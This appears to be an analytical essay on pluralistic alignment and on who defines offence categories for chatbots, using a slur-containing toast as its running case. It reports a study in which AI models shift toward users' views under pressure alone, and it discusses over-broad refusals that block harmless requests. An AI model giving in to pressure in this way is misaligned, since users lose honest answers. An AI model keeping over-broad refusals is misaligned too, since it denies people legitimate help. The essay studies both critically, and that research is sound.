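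| People affected have no real standing to contest or revise the category | Yes, if users can only rephrase their request | No, if someone must answer appeals and can change the clause |

Only the first system flattens the concept, but both might refuse the toast. Mushkani accepts a simplification if it has a limited scope and a documented rationale, keeps a record of known alternatives and dissent, and gives the people affected a right to appeal or seek revision. These conditions concern what authority a category has and how it got it, not whether its boundary is in the right place, so a developer could meet all of them and still make a bad decision about the toast.

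A firm rule against death threats isn't flattening under these conditions. Informed people rarely dispute that a sincere threat to kill someone is a threat, so the first condition isn't met. Sarcastic threats between friends are closer to the toast example.

The first condition is hard to apply because somebody disputes almost every category. A man who thinks that gay people deserve insults, for example, disputes the category of identity attack. Mushkani would exclude views that deny other people equal standing or enable targeted harm. But someone has to decide which views do so, and Mushkani wants whoever decides to name the excluded claim, give reasons and allow an appeal. This makes the decision easier to challenge, though people may still disagree about what equal standing requires.

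The conditions are also a matter of degree. Many chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer, which gives users a voice but little standing if nobody has to reply. Mushkani has not tested whether different auditors would reach the same verdict, or whether the framework improves decisions.

### The case for a fixed floor

Some labels are so clearly offensive that a company doesn't need to consult a panel about them. In 2015 Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people as "gorillas". Katzman and colleagues call this demeaning because people have long used that comparison to dehumanise Black people. Google blocked the word, and Wired reported in 2018 that the block was still there, so the app could not identify real gorillas.

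Google was right to act quickly, since delay would have exposed more people to the insult. But urgency justifies a broad correction only for as long as it takes to find a better one. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 vicious insults and 20 affectionate uses of slurs each day, and the developer needs 90 days to consult people and build a correction that separates them. Blocking both in the meantime would stop 9,000 insults and 1,800 harmless replies, which many people would accept. If the developer then forgets to remove the block for another three years, it would suppress 21,900 more harmless replies, even though a narrower correction could have stopped only the insults.

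Agreement among experts is not enough to show that a category belongs on a fixed list. For much of the 20th century, most psychiatrists treated homosexuality as an illness, and the American Psychiatric Association removed it from its list of disorders only in 1973. An auditor in 1960 could have found plenty of experts who would say the question was not reasonably contested. Many of the people the category described would have disagreed, but they had little standing to change it.

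Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, look for a firmer basis than agreement. They want every AI system to meet a "non-negotiable floor" of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever its users prefer. Above that floor, a system can adapt to different cultures and present a range of reasonable views.

Kazeev and Phan argue that an AI that reflected every population's values would endorse serious harm. For instance, surveys find that majorities reject homosexuality in countries that together have well over two billion adults. A chatbot that reflected those majorities' views might describe same-sex attraction as an illness or leave same-sex couples out of its answers. A chatbot that refused to do so would override the majority, and they see no neutral position between the two. They add that leading supporters of pluralism already exclude hateful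 answers and should say openly that some commitments are fixed.

This is a strong argument against pluralism without limits. It is a weaker argument for fixing an offence category, because Kazeev and Phan choose items for the floor that can be checked against something other than people's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against facts and competence against results. They test honesty by comparing what a model asserts with its internal probabilities, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They say that values such as gender roles have no comparable check. The question of whether a slur is offensive when friends use it seems to lack one too.

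The floor may even be too low to exclude plain insults. It excludes the claim that homosexuality is an illness, because that claim is inaccurate, but a homophobic insult need not state anything false, deceive anyone or break the law. Kazeev and Phan also say that the commitments that stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence should be fixed, and it's hard to derive all of those commitments from accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness. A principle of equal standing would support them all and exclude the insult too, but it is open to the kind of dispute that the floor was meant to avoid.

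A fixed floor also doesn't have to be permanent. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with its reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. A chatbot can keep to the current version however hard a user argues, while the developer considers whether to change the next one. On that reading, a developer could prohibit hostile slurs today and exempt the toast next month, as long as it can still revise the correction.

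## Methods that keep disagreement, and who sets the categories

A developer who sets a fixed floor still has to decide what the chatbot should do above it, where informed people disagree about requests like the toast. Researchers in "pluralistic alignment" look for ways to train models without first reducing that disagreement to a single verdict. Most of their methods add variety to a system's answers or to the preferences it represents, which Mushkani calls outcome pluralism. In procedural pluralism, the people affected share authority over the categories, the evidence and the rules for revising them, and a system can have either kind of pluralism without the other.

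### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. If asked whether a slur is offensive among friends, the model would explain both views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

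A steerably pluralistic model answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of that population think the slur is harmless among friends, the model gives that answer 30% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge problems with all three. A badly drawn Overton window gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. Steering towards a broadly defined group can stereotype its members. A model that matches a population will repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to how many people hold it, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match. *A Roadmap* also presents early evidence that standard post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic.

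The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that anyone who calls a model pluralistic should specify whose judgements define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. Building such models has also become simpler. Earlier systems combined a main model with several community-specific ones and summarised the results to produce a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to produce that range by itself.

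### Predicting each rater separately

An ordinary classifier learns the view of the largest group of raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. Whoever uses the classifier chooses the makeup of a jury of annotators, for example six men and six women. The system fills the seats with annotators who fit and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

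Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the juries implied by a large toxicity dataset. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The researchers' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

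The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The model also only predicts how jurors would vote, so no gay man reads the toast even if every seat is assigned to one. The share of non-binary people rose so much that they must have been rare among the original annotators, which gave the model less evidence of how they would vote.

### What the methods do with a divided verdict

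In the earlier example of rater pools, 70% of people outside a group and 10% of people inside it found a sentence offensive. The table shows what each method would do if the group made up 5% of the population.

| Method | What the developer chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A pool that mirrors the population | Offensive, because 67% object |
| Overton pluralism | Which answers are reasonable | The model presents both verdicts |
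| Steerable pluralism | The insiders' perspective | Not offensive, because 10% object |
| Steerable pluralism | The outsiders' perspective | Offensive, because 70% object |
| Distributional pluralism | The whole population | "Offensive" in 67% of replies |
| Jury of 12 | 6 insiders and 6 outsiders | Not offensive, because about 40% object |
| Jury of 12 | 3 insiders and 9 outsiders | Offensive, because about 55% object |

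The pluralistic methods keep information that a majority vote discards, but most can still produce either verdict, depending on what the developer chooses. They make that choice easier to see. A moderator has to decide deliberately to give outsiders nine of the twelve seats, whereas an auditor who recruits whoever is available may never notice the imbalance.

The methods also suit different tasks. Presenting both verdicts works well when someone asks whether the word is offensive, but the man planning the party wants a toast, which the chatbot must either write or refuse to write. Matching the population would be worse, because if the chatbot refused whenever it sampled the verdict "offensive", it would refuse him about two times in three, and he could keep asking until it wrote the toast.

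Steering comes closest to what he needs, but it is hard to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed the decision processes of particular organisations. In one domain, some models followed the process much better than others, yet their final decisions were about equally accurate. A chatbot steered towards gay men's views might likewise write the toast only because it had become lenient about slurs in general.

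### Training a model on disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters and the treatment of their disagreements affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. The replies came from an unfiltered model, so some were likely to be objectionable. Each person rated five replies on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

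People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

The researchers used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the ratings. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' new replies. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the models without this training.

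| What the researchers varied | Version | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings lowered the score by 0.084, more than twice as much. The engineer who picks the aggregation rule may therefore influence the model more than the recruiter who balances the raters by gender.

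Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that inclusive methods make models safer, but their results support a narrower claim. Averaging also reduces each reply to one rating, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come from using everyone's answers, whether or not the disagreement between them is preserved. Training on unanimous ratings probably did badly in part because raters were unanimous about only 15% of replies, which left little to train on.

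The experiment also measures success by how little toxicity another model detects, so a chatbot could do very well by refusing every toast that contained a slur. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but that doesn't show how it would score the cases people disagree on most.

Training for several values at once also had a drawback. Toxicity scores fell by 0.243 in models trained only to be less toxic, but by 0.159 in models also trained for emotional awareness. The models trained for both were not significantly more emotionally aware.

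### Categories that a developer can switch off

A developer could also keep a category out of the model's weights. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents each restricted category with a few "control tokens", which are lists of numbers that the system places before a user's message as if they were extra words. Training adjusts only these numbers, so the developer can remove a category by leaving out its tokens.

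The researchers tested five subjects that a developer might restrict for children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. With tokens restricting one category, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.8% of the requests it was meant to refuse and 4.3% of those it should have answered. With a written instruction instead, it refused 76.7% and 10.2%, respectively. When four categories were restricted, the instruction stopped only 44.5% of restricted requests, while the tokens stopped all of them.

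This makes a category easy to remove but not to redraw. To exempt the toast from "identity attack", the developer would have to retrain the tokens on new examples, although that means adjusting about 20,000 numbers instead of 8 billion. The tokens also only add restrictions. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested requests that ordinary models accept, so removing the tokens restored the model's usual answers. If post-training has already taught a chatbot to refuse the toast, removing tokens would not undo that refusal.

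### More answers to the same question

The main objection to all these methods is that they allow different verdicts but keep the same set of labels. A jury of gay men could vote that the toast is not toxic, but couldn't tell the system that "toxic" is the wrong thing to ask about, or that it should judge hostility separately from vocabulary. Ali and colleagues' participants likewise rated five qualities that the researchers had chosen. Mushkani argues that a system can offer several answers, adapt to different users and match a population while its underlying categories stay fixed.

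The methods also sort people into disputed categories. Gordon and colleagues try to avoid treating groups as uniform by predicting each person's judgment and showing how much those judgments differ. But the moderator still fills the jury seats by race, gender or politics, and a person whose identity doesn't fit the available categories can't be chosen for that identity.

As the DIVE image ratings showed, a person's group may also be a poor guide to their judgement. Among Ali and colleagues' participants, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, well short of consensus. A developer who trains on "Black feedback" or "conservative feedback" gives the model a single answer from a group whose members disagree.

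Developers still have a reason to collect demographic information despite these objections. Without it, nobody would know that 90% of insiders accepted a sentence that most outsiders wanted to ban. But it is better suited to finding such disagreements than to concluding that a person's identity determines their vote.

### From 634 concepts to one preferred image

The set of labels can narrow even when members of the public help write it. Mushkani describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations to train an image generator to depict more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. People then compared pairs of generated images on one to three of these criteria. *LIVS* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, acknowledges that the project is limited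 to one mid-sized, multicultural city.

Mushkani counts 37,710 comparisons across 13,462 images. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports more than 100,000 comparisons, perhaps because it counts each criterion separately. It also notes that participants could give a neutral answer, which the researchers kept because it might reflect ambiguity or a conflict between values.

Much of this detail disappeared in training because the method needed one preferred image from each pair, which the researchers chose by majority vote. Suppose ten people compare two designs for a public square. Six find the first more inviting, two choose the second and two are neutral. The model learns that the first is better, just as it would if all ten had chosen it.

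The training still worked in the ordinary sense that people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, although neutral answers remained common. Mushkani accepts that preference training can improve results and objects only to what it leaves out.

Some of that loss was unavoidable. Dividing the comparisons evenly among all 634 concepts would have left about 59 for each, too few to train a model on thousands of varied images. An even split among six criteria would have given each about 6,300. Participants also helped choose the six, which gave them more influence than most people have over an auditor's list.

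But the majority vote wasn't necessary. Mushkani suggests learning a separate preference for each criterion, or training the model to predict how many people would be neutral. With separate preferences, the developer would still have to combine the criteria eventually, but could change how much each one counts without asking participants again. It is unclear how far participants could revise the criteria once the model was trained.

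### Agreement within a single conversation

A chatbot can express many views across its users and still show each user only one. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this happens when a model adapts to what each user already believes. If one man insists that the slur is affectionate and another that it is always an insult, the chatbot may agree with both. An auditor who pooled the two conversations would find both views, even though the chatbot had shown each man only his own.

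Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations on subjects such as health, money and relationships. In each, the user asked for guidance and expressed a contested opinion. After the model replied, the user insisted or complained without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of these conversations. GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a smaller set of 100.

Three annotators then judged why the models had changed their positions. They found a good reason, such as a new argument, for 18.4% of Claude's changes and 11.2% of GPT-4o's. They classed 49.1% and 62.3%, respectively, as giving in to pressure, and the rest as mixed. Both models held firm more often when the claim could be checked against facts, which is a concern for offence categories because they often can't be checked that way.

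The study is small, and newer models have replaced both models tested. Annotators had to count ambiguous cases as giving in, so the figures may overstate how often the models gave in, although the paper describes them as a minimum. The user never offered a reason, so a model could change its position for a good reason only if it generated one itself.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask whose idea of a good reason the annotators applied. One annotator might accept a user's experience of how friends use a word, while another might want published research. The dispute about the toast would then become a dispute about how to grade the conversation. The researchers suggest reporting results under several standards, but someone would still have to choose the standards.

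### Meta's rule on the word "shaheed"

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is largely a problem of governance, because a system can serve some people's aims at the expense of others'. On this view, whether the people affected can contest the decisions behind a model matters more than how many opinions the model can express. The best-documented example of people contesting a category comes from social media, not chatbots.

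"Shaheed" is an Arabic word that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". It can also describe someone who died in an accident or as a victim of violence, and it is also a personal name. Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous. Until 2024, it treated any use of the word for someone on that list as praise and removed it, even from news reports. Meta believed the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

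The company began reviewing the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), the Board found the ban far too broad. For example, Meta would remove a complaint about the condition of a road if the road's name included "shaheed" and the name of someone on the list.

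The Board also concluded that the rule discouraged reviewers from considering context, which led them to mistakenly remove more posts about people who were not on the list. By that account, the category had become entrenched even in cases Meta didn't write it for.

Meta had proposed allowing the word unless a post contained other praise or one of six signs of violence. The Board narrowed these to three: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Posts that reported on, condemned or neutrally discussed a listed person would be exempt. Some Board members disagreed because terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, and a few thought this danger justified the existing ban.

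The Board's opinion was advisory, but Meta had to respond within 60 days. Meta first tested the three signs on real posts. According to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”*, it found that the narrower list caught the most potentially harmful content, and in July 2024 it committed to adopting the recommendation in full. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) confirms that the rule changed. It adds that the Board's data team later measured a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

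The increase suggests that the change in written policy took effect on the platforms. It is weaker evidence of how much the rule had suppressed, because news events also affect how often people use the word. It covers only widely seen posts and doesn't show how many of them glorified violence.

Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, so the old rule could have survived in them after the policy changed. The Board asked for accuracy figures that outsiders could compare across languages, which might have revealed this. Meta declined to publish them but expanded its public explanation of how its classifiers work. The digital-rights group SMEX called Meta's response vague and objected that the company still would not publish its list of dangerous people or its banned terms.

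The people most affected could comment on the rule but not change it. Of the 101 public comments the Board accepted, 72 came from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. The Board could recommend a new boundary, but Meta decided whether to adopt it and kept control of the list that determines whom the rule covers.

### Categories written by the public

Community-led audits give people outside a company more freedom to define harms. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop on bias bounties, run by Queer in AI, an organisation for LGBTQ people in the field. In a bias bounty, a company rewards people who find biased behaviour in its systems, and the company normally decides what counts as bias. At the workshop, some teams took an existing list of AI harms and added what it lacked for queer people who are also marginalised in other ways. Others listed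 the harms that a particular system might cause and built their own classification from them. Teams could also propose a different format for the bounties.

The teams made similar criticisms of bias bounties whichever task they chose. Participants could change any category on their own lists, but no developer had to adopt the results. Such a workshop may also miss people who don't want to be seen near an LGBTQ event, and those people could well view a slur differently from people who are openly gay.

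Collective Constitutional AI trains a model on principles drawn from public input. It builds on a method in which a developer writes a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers during training. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues invited members of the public to propose and vote on guidelines for a chatbot. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and then trained a model on the result.

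The public could therefore add a new category to the constitution, but four of the researchers turned the guidelines into the final text. That step matters when a category is disputed. If people had voted for both "don't attack gay people" and "let communities use their own language", whoever combined the two would have decided how to treat the toast.

Anthropic trained a model on the public's constitution, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that it performed at least as well as the model trained on the company's own constitution. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the public exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any particular principle, so changing the constitution might not change their behaviour in the same way.

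*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also describes the process as a kind of majority rule, so a small group can't win a vote about its own language without support from outsiders. Publishing the principles would make the result easier to challenge, but the group would still need a right to reopen the question.

### A checklist for authority over categories

Mushkani proposes a checklist for finding out whether people have such a right. It has five parts, which the table applies to the toast.

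| Part | Question for the auditor | Evidence a developer might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can people affected contest the categories? | A published reason for the definition of "identity attack" and a way to challenge it |
| Epistemic inclusion | What counts as evidence? | Gay users' accounts of how they use the word, as well as raters' scores |
| Procedural authority | Do participants have power or only a voice? | A named person who must answer objections, or a panel that can suspend the rule |
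| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results show disagreement and uncertainty? | The number of "unsure" ratings and the range of opinion within each group |
| Lifecycle accountability | Who is responsible after release? | A date for reviewing the rule and a record of appeals |

The auditor marks each part as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown. There is no total score, so a developer can't make up for ignoring appeals by holding more workshops. If auditors disagree, they record the disagreement.

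Mushkani expects developers to exaggerate procedural authority the most of all the items on the list, and so distinguishes degrees of it. Consultation lets people speak, and co-design lets them influence the categories. Others may have the power to make a particular decision, stop a release or demand an answer to an appeal. By this standard, the public comments on "shaheed" were consultation. The Oversight Board had more authority because Meta had to answer it, but the Board couldn't require Meta to change the rule. The voters in Collective Constitutional AI came closer to co-design, although only for the version of the model trained on their principles.

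The checklist gives nobody the power to change a category. It can show that this power is missing, but a developer would have to grant it or a regulator require it. Mushkani has applied the checklist only to three urban projects and reports no category that changed as a result.

It could also create a lot of work for the people it is meant to help. If every developer asked gay users to review its definition of an identity attack, a fairly small number of volunteers might answer the same questions many times. Mushkani therefore wants developers to pay participants, limit what they ask of them and commit to responding.
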